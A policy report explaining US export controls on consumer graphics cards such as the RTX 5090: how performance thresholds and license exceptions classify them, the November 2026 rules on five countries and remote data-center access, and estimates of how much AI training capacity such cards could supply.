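# Export Controls on Consumer GPUs: Options for Tightening Them and What They Cost

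## Graphics cards, their supply chain and export licensing

Export controls on consumer GPUs require sellers to get government permission before sending certain gaming graphics cards to certain countries or buyers. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that computes the images on a screen. A consumer GPU is one designed and marketed for gaming or personal computers, such as the GeForce RTX 5090 from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China, chiefly to limit the computing power available there for artificial intelligence. Those restrictions centre on data-center GPUs, which are designed or marketed for server halls. The strongest consumer GPUs can do some of the same work, and shops sell them to the public.

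The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses.

### What a graphics card computes

A 4K screen has about eight million pixels, and a game redraws all of them sixty or more times a second. Each pixel's color comes from a short calculation that depends little on neighboring pixels, so a GPU runs thousands of these calculations at once. To place objects in a scene, the chip multiplies their coordinates by numbers arranged in grids, called matrices, and adds up the products.

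A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, mostly performs the same operation at a larger scale. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, which are numbers learned in training. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications, and nearly all of them can run at the same time. Matrix multiplication is the main operation both in training, which adjusts the weights using a very large body of data, and in running the finished model to produce an answer.

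Nvidia's gaming cards have contained circuits specialized for this operation since 2018, and games use them. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) lists AI-assisted rendering, in which a small neural network fills in part of the picture, among the features that drive demand for new cards. Removing the AI circuits would therefore make a gaming card worse for games, although Nvidia has previously throttled the AI performance of some consumer models.

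### How consumer and data-center GPUs differ

The plainest difference between consumer and data-center GPUs is memory. A model's weights have to be held in memory next to the chip. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and the H200, an Nvidia data-center GPU, has 141. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single H200 but needs at least three RTX 5090s. Memory speed matters as much as size, because a chip generating text rereads the weights for each word or part of a word it produces. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, and the RTX 5090 at about 1.8.

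When a model is spread over several chips, the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. The H200 does this over NVLink, a dedicated connection to other GPUs that carries up to 900 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090 lacks such a connection and sends the data through a PC's ordinary expansion slot, at roughly a seventh of that rate. The slower connection matters little for a model that fits on one card, but it is a severe handicap for training a large model on thousands of cards.

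A gaming card is thick, has its own fans and suits a roomy desktop case, whereas a data-center GPU fits into a dense rack and relies on the server for cooling. However, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild consumer cards with more memory or in a form that suits a server. Nvidia's driver license also forbids using many consumer cards in data centers, so a buyer who ignores it has limited access to support and warranty. IAPS judged these obstacles manageable for anyone willing to make a substantial engineering effort.

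The effort is tempting because of price. IAPS put high-end consumer GPUs at less than a tenth of the price of data-center GPUs, with three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. By October 2026 buyers usually had to pay more than $7,000 for one, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, and one special edition cost $11,229. Unless data-center GPU prices rose as steeply, the price advantage of consumer GPUs is probably now much smaller than IAPS assumed.

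### From chip designer to second-hand buyer

Nvidia designs the RTX 5090's chip in California, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, fabricates it in Taiwan. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to board makers, such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, which mount them on a circuit board with memory, power supply and cooling to make the card, known in the trade as an add-in board. Board makers sell to distributors, the wholesalers that supply retailers, system builders and other resellers; large PC makers often buy direct. A retailer sells the card to its first user, on its own or inside a finished computer. In October 2026, buying a finished computer was often the cheaper way to get the card. The first user may resell the card some years later.

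Sellers further along this route know less about their buyers. Nvidia knows its board makers, which are few and large. A board maker knows its distributors, and a distributor knows the shops and system builders that hold accounts with it, but neither usually learns who ends up with a given card. The retailer is the first firm to deal with the user, and it usually records only what it needs for payment and delivery, which is a name and address for an online order and nothing for a cash sale. A second-hand seller may know only the buyer's username. Retailers have had little reason to ask users for more information, and the companies with the staff to screen customers rarely deal with users.

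Around the end of September 2026, the American electronics retailer Micro Center began requiring RTX 5090 buyers to sign a declaration. The form covers the buyer's legal name, address, photo ID, telephone number and email and, if somebody else will use the card, that person's name, the place of installation and the purpose, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). Buyers also declare that the card will not leave the United States. The paperwork follows federal guidance against diversion (the movement of controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow), but no federal rule appears to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

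Two gaps limit the usefulness of such a form. It has no space for the card's serial number, 快科技 noted, so an investigator who finds a card abroad could not use the form to trace the card to the person who signed. TechSpot raised the case of an honest buyer who sells the computer years later to somebody who ships it overseas.

### How many cards

Board makers shipped about 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, according to the market analyst Jon Peddie, whose firm counts shipments each quarter. They shipped 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), and 11.2 million in the third (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). These figures imply about 35 million cards in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia designs the chips for most desktop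 cards, about 90% in the second quarter according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. AMD and Intel, also American companies, divide most of the rest.

The totals include every class of desktop card but not the graphics chips in laptops. Cards powerful enough to concern export officials are a minority, as the average price suggests. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) puts the market in the third quarter of 2025 at 12.0 million boards and $8.8 billion, or about $730 a board. An RTX 5090 cost several times as much even at its list price.

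Sales are now falling for reasons that have little to do with export rules. Shipments fell by 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with average third-quarter growth of 13.6% over the past ten years. Peddie attributes the drop mainly to the cost of memory, as AI data centers absorb the supply, and to gamers who had bought early to avoid price rises. He expects shipments to fall by 9.1% a year from 2025, to 33.6 million cards in 2028. Only a quarter earlier, his firm had projected a decline of 2.5% a year to 2030. Any attempt to measure a new control's effect on sales will therefore have to account for a changing baseline.

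### What counts as an export, and what a license is

Under US law, an export includes sending or taking an item out of the country "in any manner" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.13 Export*), whether it is a container of graphics cards or a single card in a suitcase. The Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when a gaming café in Malaysia sells its cards to a nearby data center.

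Whether any of these movements needs a license depends on the item's classification on the US control list, the destination, the end user and the end use. A license is permission from BIS for a transaction, given on application. A firm also needs a license to export advanced computing items to a company headquartered in a country of concern (Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China), even if that company takes delivery elsewhere. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

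A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. The exporter certifies that the conditions hold by using the exception, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to approve each sale. This suits goods that sell in volume. But under its *Part 740*, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice, and may order the return of a shipment already on its way. Some consumer GPUs go to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC).

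BIS reviews license applications under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets conditions on matters such as supply to American customers and independent testing. The change covers only exports from the United States, so reexports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. In its notice of the change, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default, which suggests that a presumption of denial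 reduces trade partly by discouraging firms from applying.

Most graphics cards never pass through the United States, but American export rules can still cover them through the foreign-direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chips commonly meet this test because their makers depend on American design software and manufacturing tools. A card that a Taiwanese firm assembles in China or Vietnam and sells to a shop in Dubai can therefore be subject to US law at every step. Not every sale subject to the EAR needs a license, so the seller must check the card's classification, destination, user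 and use. For advanced computing items, the rule applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The aim of the controls, and the difficulty with consumer cards

BIS warns in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models that support military and intelligence work. The agency's examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The press release for the rule also commits the United States to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". Morrison Foerster describe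 the purpose more broadly, as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. If the concern is a particular military project, a few thousand gaming cards reaching it might matter, but if the concern is China's total computing power, only very large numbers would.

Supporters of tighter controls on consumer GPUs can cite IAPS's conclusion that Chinese actors were probably already using American-designed gaming cards for small and moderate AI workloads, and could acquire millions of cards within the decade under the policy and enforcement it examined. Restrictions on data-center GPUs also raise the value of any substitute that stays easy to buy. But tighter controls would also affect people who buy these cards to play games, edit film or do research, and who have nothing to do with the conduct the controls address. A license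 requirement, an identity check or a ban on resale would apply to them too, because a seller with an order for a single card can rarely tell a gamer from someone buying for a smuggler.

A hundred thousand diverted cards would make a large cluster, but they would be only about one in 450 of the desktop cards shipped in 2025. If retailers screened every buyer, sold one card to each customer, caught every diverter and wrongly refused only 1% of lawful customers, they would still turn away four or five lawful customers for each diverter. Confining the check to the most powerful models would improve the ratio, since diverters want those and most gamers buy cheaper cards. So would checking further up the supply chain, where a reseller that orders cards by the pallet is easier to spot than a single customer in a shop. IAPS put much of its emphasis on checks at that level. It urged BIS to grant license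 exceptions to the few American companies that dominate the market only if they do stronger due diligence, and it urged exporters to refuse distributors whose cards are reasonably likely to end up in a data center.

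## What US rules now require for a given consumer card

An exporter needs US government permission to send an RTX 5090 to China. Under the published rules, it can send an RTX 5090 D, which uses the same chip with limited AI performance, to an ordinary Chinese customer without a license. The rules treat the two cards differently because of a calculation based on their published specifications. The exporter does that calculation first, then checks whether the maker designed or marketed the card for data centers, and finally checks the destination, where the buyer is headquartered and whether a license exception applies.

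### Calculating a card's performance

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. AI chips typically run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

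The TPP formula counts each multiplication and each addition in a matrix multiplication as a separate operation. Chip makers count the same way on their datasheets, so an exporter can usually start from the advertised figure.

To calculate TPP, the exporter must halve the "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) that Nvidia advertises for its gaming cards, because that figure assumes sparsity. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of a model's weights if the developers have set two in every four to zero, which doubles the chip's nominal speed. The advertised figure includes this doubling, but TPP counts only operations on dense matrices, in which the chip skips nothing.

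Nvidia advertises 3,352 TOPS at 4 bits for the RTX 5090. Halving that to 1,676 and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 6,704. An exporter who forgot to halve the figure would get 13,408. For the RTX 5090 D, half of the advertised 2,375 TOPS is 1,187.5, which gives a TPP of 4,750. Nvidia's figures for the older RTX 4090 and RTX 4090 D are for 8-bit numbers, so their multiplier is 8.

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, which in these cards is the whole chip. The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's published specifications and includes the RTX 5080, the next model below the RTX 5090, for comparison.

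| Card | Advertised AI TOPS | Bit length | TOPS without sparsity | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 8 | 660.5 | 5,284 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090 D | 1,177 | 8 | 588.5 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 4 | 1,676 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 4 | 1,187.5 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 4 | 900.5 | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 |

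The RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules, stay below 4,800 by about 2% and 1% respectively. A board maker that advertised an RTX 4090 D running 2% faster would put it over that threshold. Because the highest result counts, limiting the RTX 5090 D's speed at 4 bits would not be enough if the chip kept its full speed at 8 or 16 bits.

### 3A090 and the data-center test

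The entry for advanced computing chips on the US control list is 3A090. When BIS created it in October 2022, it covered only chips that combined high performance with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The RTX 4090 met the performance threshold, but its connection was too slow for the entry to apply, so exporters could sell it freely. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test and introduced performance density, partly to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. The change took effect in November 2023 and brought the RTX 4090 under control.

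Two parts of the entry matter for graphics cards:

- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers weaker chips with a performance density below 5.92. The chip must have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

On these numbers alone, every card in the table would fall under 3A090.a, including the RTX 5080. But a note to the entry exempts most gaming cards, because 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 unless it is "designed or marketed" for use in data centers. The exemption covers the RTX 4090 D, RTX 5090 D and RTX 5080, but not the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, whose TPPs are 4,800 or above. Because those two are consumer products, exporters may still ship them under two license exceptions that are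 not available for data-center chips in 3A090.a.

The test depends on how the maker designed and advertised the card, not on how the buyer uses it. An RTX 5090 in a warehouse full of AI servers is still classified as a consumer GPU. A card fails the test if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. If a board maker fitted an RTX 5090 D with a server-rack cooler and advertised it for AI data centers, the card would probably change from uncontrolled to controlled under 3A090.a, because its density of 6.3 is above 5.92. The control list does not specify which features make a card a data-center design, so an exporter of a borderline card has to rely on the maker's documents.

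A controlled card remains controlled when it is built into a PC, because a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain 3A090 chips. BIS uses subparagraphs ending in ".z", such as 5A992.z, for products that would otherwise belong elsewhere on the list because they use encryption.

A card outside 3A090 can still need a license. Exporting anything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary office graphics card, requires one if the recipient is among most listed entities (companies or bodies on a US government list that restricts exports to them). BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that it had received such an instruction for the H20, a data-center GPU made for China, and for chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The five cards in the table have much lower memory bandwidth than the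 H20, but outsiders cannot always learn every rule that applies to a product from the published text.

### Destination and headquarters

Exporting a card covered by 3A090 requires a license or a license exception if the destination is in BIS Country Group D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns, such as Vietnam), D:4 (missile technology concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) or D:5 (arms-embargoed countries, such as China), apart from some close partners. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the requirement worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule rescinded it and restored the narrower list of countries, with five additions.

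The exporter must also find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the license requirement for companies from countries of concern applies in every destination outside the United States. An RTX 5090 for the Berlin office of a Shenzhen company therefore needs a license or an exception, while a German company can buy the same card without either. The headquarters test applies to companies and other entities, so it doesn't cover a Chinese citizen who buys a card to use at home in Berlin, although taking the card to China later would be a reexport.

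The table shows how the rules apply to an RTX 5090 if neither the buyer nor the intended use triggers a separate restriction.

| Destination and buyer | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| Germany or Japan, local buyer | No license |
| Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, local buyer or distributor | Exception ACA, without notice to BIS |
| China, one named end user | Exception NAC, after notice to BIS |
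| China, a distributor's stock for resale | An individual license |
| Germany, office of a Chinese-headquartered company | Exception NAC for a shipment from another country |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, local buyer | An individual license, unless BIS has extended ACA to these countries |
| The same five countries, US-headquartered company | No license for the destination, but the exporter must report |

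Few other exceptions are available. The December 2025 version of BIS's *License Exceptions* gives a closed list of exceptions for shipping 3A090 items to the D groups and to companies from countries of concern. Besides NAC and ACA, the list covers uses such as repair, replacement parts and supply to the US government, but it omits the usual exception for travelers' baggage. Someone who moves to Shanghai with a desktop PC containing an RTX 5090 therefore has no simple way to comply. A gaming laptop does not raise this problem, because Nvidia advertises 1,824 TOPS for the laptop chip it also calls RTX 5090, which gives a TPP of only 3,648.

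### Notified Advanced Computing

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) allows exports and reexports of controlled consumer GPUs to countries of concern, and to companies headquartered there, after notice to BIS. It also covers data-center chips in 3A090.b. The steps below follow BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, which gives the wording adopted in 2024.

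1. The exporter checks that no other restriction applies. NAC does not override the controls on particular buyers and uses in part 744 of the EAR, apart from one narrow case, or the embargoes in part 746. Russia and Iran are both under US arms embargoes, for example, but BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) lists them among the countries that part 746 excludes.
2. At least 25 calendar days before shipping, the exporter files a notice through BIS's online licensing system. It gives the card's TPP and performance density and attaches a data sheet that shows how the maker designed and marketed the card.
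3. BIS has 25 days from registration to tell the exporter that a license is necessary. If it has not done so, its tracking system gives an answer on the 25th day: either a confirmation number or a statement that the exporter cannot use NAC and must apply for a license. A lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event or a system failure lasting several days stops the clock.
4. The exporter obtains a written purchase order before each shipment and enters the confirmation number in the electronic export filing. Commercial samples do not need a purchase order.
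5. Further shipments of the same card to the same end user need no new notice until they exceed the quantity or value in the original one. The exporter may base those figures on estimated future sales.

NAC requires a positive answer from BIS before the first shipment, which an ordinary license exception does not. In practice it is closer to a fast license application with a fixed deadline. The regulation does not list grounds on which BIS may refuse.

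BIS's filing instructions, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, also limit each notice to one ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods abroad) and one end user (the party that will use them). BIS returns notices that name more. A distributor cannot be a party to the notice. A notice may cover up to six items, but BIS recommends limiting it to one model number. "Items" seems to mean product types, not individual cards, since the exporter states the quantity separately.

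These conditions rule out retail sale. Suppose a Chinese wholesaler wants 5,000 RTX 5090s for computer shops. The wholesaler cannot be a party, and no one can name the end users yet because a shop normally doesn't know who will buy a card until the moment of sale. Even if 5,000 gamers ordered in advance, the exporter would have to file 5,000 notices and wait up to 25 days for each answer.

NAC works much better for an organization that buys for its own use, such as a university laboratory, an animation studio or a chain of gaming cafés. The regulation doesn't cap the number of cards in a notice, so a single company could ask for several thousand, enough for a sizable AI cluster, with no more paperwork than a gamer needs for one. BIS can refuse, and it sees the buyer's name, which it would not if the cards were sold through shops. But the procedure favors large buyers, who could do more to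 advance AI development, over the individual gamers for whom the cards are made.

### Advanced Computing Authorized

The companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. The October 2023 rule had a single exception, NAC, for both kinds of destination. BIS split it in two in April 2024, and the Census Bureau, which collects electronic export filings, explained the change to exporters in *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*.

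ACA covers the same products as NAC but applies to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 other than countries of concern. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must make sure the buyer is not headquartered in a country of concern and no part 744 or 746 restriction applies. The regulation does not exclude distributors or limit the number of end users. A wholesaler can therefore supply RTX 5090s to shops in Dubai or Hanoi, while the same arrangement in Shanghai would need an individual license.

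ACA also authorizes transfers (in-country) within countries of concern. If an animation studio in China receives RTX 5090s under NAC and later sells them to another Chinese company, ACA can cover the sale, again without notice to BIS. The studio must have a purchase order, and the new owner must not be a listed entity or plan a prohibited use. An exporter who knew from the start that the studio meant to resell the cards would have named a false end user. But a resale that was not planned at the time of export is lawful, so BIS may not know where the cards are after the first buyer sells them.

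The wording also leaves a gap for some sales within third countries. NAC covers exports and reexports to companies from countries of concern, wherever they are, but not transfers within a third country. ACA covers transfers but excludes those companies. If a shop in Munich sells an RTX 5090 to a Chinese company's local office, neither exception clearly fits, and on a literal reading the shop needs a license. The same card would qualify for NAC if the company ordered it from a supplier in another country. BIS may not have intended this, and few shops probably know about it.

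### The five countries added in November 2026

The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, meaning the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into force before taking comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so details may still change. The rule requires a license to send "advanced semiconductors" to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it considers their risk of diversion higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries in consultation with the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

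The requirement very probably covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. BIS placed it in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which already required licenses to export 3A090 items to other destinations, and 3A090 includes consumer GPUs with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Neither the rule's summary nor its outline of the main changes exempts consumer products. The RTX 4090 D, RTX 5090 D and RTX 5080 are outside 3A090, so the new requirement doesn't apply to them. The license requirement depends on a card's classification, even though BIS describes the aim as preventing the use of chips in data centers that can train or run advanced AI, which has little to do with a gaming card in a shop.

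It is less clear whether a license exception removes the need for an individual license. In the 2024 wording, ACA applies to Groups D:1 and D:4, which contain none of the five countries, and NAC applies only to countries of concern and companies from them. If that wording still stands, a wholesaler needs an individual license to supply RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore but can supply a shop in Dubai under ACA. That would be odd, because both cities are trading hubs from which cards could be diverted.

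The rule amends part 740, which contains both exceptions, but this doesn't show that either one changed, because BIS also had to remove exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several of these and kept one, for manufacturing. NAC and ACA predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding it would not by itself abolish them. But the summary and outline mention neither exception, and they leave open whether BIS extended ACA to the five countries. BIS could clarify this with brief guidance. Until then, an exporter should assume that an RTX 5090 for a local buyer in one of those countries needs a license, unless the amended § 740.8 expressly allows ACA for that country.

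Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries, all except Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). This does not resolve the question for gaming cards.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the requirement for the five countries, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption helps an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia, or an American film studio with an office in Singapore. It does little for gamers, who are individuals and mostly buy from local shops. An American PC maker with a factory in Malaysia may be able to import cards under the exemption, since Morrison Foerster describes it as open to ultimate consignees as well as end users. The finished PCs would still contain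 controlled chips, so the company would have to check the rules again before selling them to local customers.

The requirement covers transfers within the five countries, so it may also apply to second-hand sales. A gamer in Kuala Lumpur who sells a used RTX 4090 to a neighbor makes a transfer (in-country), which would need a license unless an exception applies. BIS is unlikely to pursue such a case, but a platform or dealer that handles many used cards has more reason to worry. The rule gives only 30 days of relief to qualifying shipments that were en route when it took effect.

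### Cards in overseas data centers

The November rule also restricts using controlled chips to provide computing power remotely to companies from countries of concern. Until then, such a company could usually rent access in a third country to chips it could not import. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The new rule narrows that position. It also contains statements about the legality of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

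Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows controlled chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in a country of concern. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. The control applies worldwide and covers 3A090 chips other than memory, and computers that contain them. BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

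At 6,704 TPP each, it takes 1,790 RTX 5090s to cross the threshold, compared with about 2,271 RTX 4090s or 758 H200s. At the October 2026 price of roughly $7,000 each, the 5090s would cost about $12.5 million before servers and networking. An operator with fewer than 1,790 RTX 5090s and no other controlled chips can rent all of them to a Chinese company without triggering § 744.24. The RTX 5090 D is not a 3A090 item, so shipping any number of them to such a data center would not require a license under this provision.

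BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading cards over several buildings. BIS is less clear about whether to add customers together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a country of concern and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 1,000 RTX 5090s at the same site, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key subjects for public comment.

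The obligation continues after the original export. A data center that buys RTX 5090s for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies needs a license at that point, even if the operator took no part in the export. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before the rule must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to continue. Building controlled US-origin cards into a foreign-made system does not avoid the requirement either. Foreign products with a small share of US content are normally outside the EAR, but this exclusion does not apply when a party knows of the prohibited use.

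Neither license exception, NAC or ACA, can authorize a shipment that needs a license under § 744.24. A distributor in Dubai may receive RTX 5090s for local gamers under ACA. But if the supplier knows that 2,000 of the cards are going to a data center that will rent them to a Chinese AI company, it needs an individual license.

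## How much AI computing power consumer cards could supply

Tighter controls can withhold only the computing power that consumer GPUs would otherwise have supplied. That amount depends on how many cards AI developers in countries of concern could collect, how much useful work each card would do, and what other chips those developers can get. IAPS estimated the amount for China in about 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and several of its forecasts can now be compared with later evidence.

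### The IAPS forecast

IAPS imagined a "stockpiler", one or more Chinese actors trying to collect as many high-end consumer GPUs as their money and market access allowed. It simulated the purchases through 2035 in three scenarios:

- In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls from the United States and its allies. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on consumer GPUs changed little.
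- In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would probably react, and treated the result as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and has to get some of its cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded stockpiler could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, and perhaps millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. IAPS also estimated, based on a literature review and interviews with experts in distributed computing, that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

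IAPS expected the stockpile to have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. That would still be enough to repeat OpenAI's training of GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use, but not to keep up with the leading developers.

The simulations assume that China is determined to stockpile, so they estimate what it could collect, which may be much more than it will. IAPS thought China would largely lose its incentive to stockpile if it made enough AI chips of its own and built good software for them.

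### Why a thousand cards do less than their TPP suggests

By TPP, 1,000 RTX 5090s equal 423 H200s, but the ratio is very different for other specifications. The table uses figures from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training language models on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Measure | RTX 5090 | H200 | Number of H200s equal to 1,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
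| TPP | 6,704 | 15,832 | 423 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 375 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 227 |
| Speed in 8-bit training (trillion operations/s) | 419 | 1,979 | 212 |
| Connection to other GPUs in the server | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 142 |
| Power consumption | 575 W | 700 W | 821 |

The difference between the TPP and training-speed rows comes from a limit that Nvidia puts on its gaming cards. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and developers usually keep the running total in 32-bit numbers during training so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it multiplies 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and keeps the total in 32 bits. Its TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, where the limit does not apply.

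This penalty could shrink if developers learn to train large models reliably at 4 bits. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second, not far below the H200's 8-bit speed, and the H200 has no 4-bit circuits. Training at 4 bits would therefore bring the RTX 5090 much closer to the H200 in arithmetic speed, but it wouldn't improve the card's memory or connections.

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can handle. Training takes far more memory than running the finished model, because the card must also hold the latest corrections to the weights and a record of earlier ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, that record alone takes 12 GB in the usual 32-bit format, according to Schultheis and Alistarh's *LLMQ* (2025). Their software stores much of this data in the PC's ordinary memory while the card works on something else. This lets one mid-range gaming card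 with 16 GB train a model with 7 billion weights, and four RTX 4090s train one with 32 billion.

A model that fits in memory may still take too long to train. The four RTX 4090s processed 3,400 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each weight, or 640 billion tokens for this one. At that speed, training would take the four cards about six years.

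Developers speed up training by adding cards, but slow connections between the cards limit the gain. Each card, or small group of cards, works through its own batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups must then combine their results before starting the next batch, and this exchange takes up a larger share of each training step as more cards are added. When Luo and colleagues went from 24 RTX 5090s to 96, the speed of each card fell from 238 to 192 trillion operations a second, so four times as many cards did about 3.2 times as much work in the same time.

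The Tsinghua team got that result by modifying Nvidia's driver software. The standard driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to one another, so the data has to go through the server's main memory. The change raised two-way bandwidth from 32 to 111 GB/s. Nvidia does not support such changes. The same training runs on the standard driver, but more slowly.

Power and cooling add to the cost. Matching the 8-bit training speed of one H200 takes almost five RTX 5090s, which together draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H200. The cooling system has to remove all of that power as heat.

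### What the Tsinghua project shows about training

Luo and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. They put the computing cost at $6,900, leaving out data preparation, failed runs and salaries.

They also calculated that the RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much 8-bit or 16-bit performance per dollar as the H200. This probably overstates the RTX 5090's advantage, because its $0.31 an hour is the team's own cost for hardware and electricity spread over five years, while the H200's $4.00 an hour is a rental price that includes the provider's profit. An owner who could run an H200 for less than about $1.46 an hour would get more performance per dollar than with RTX 5090s.

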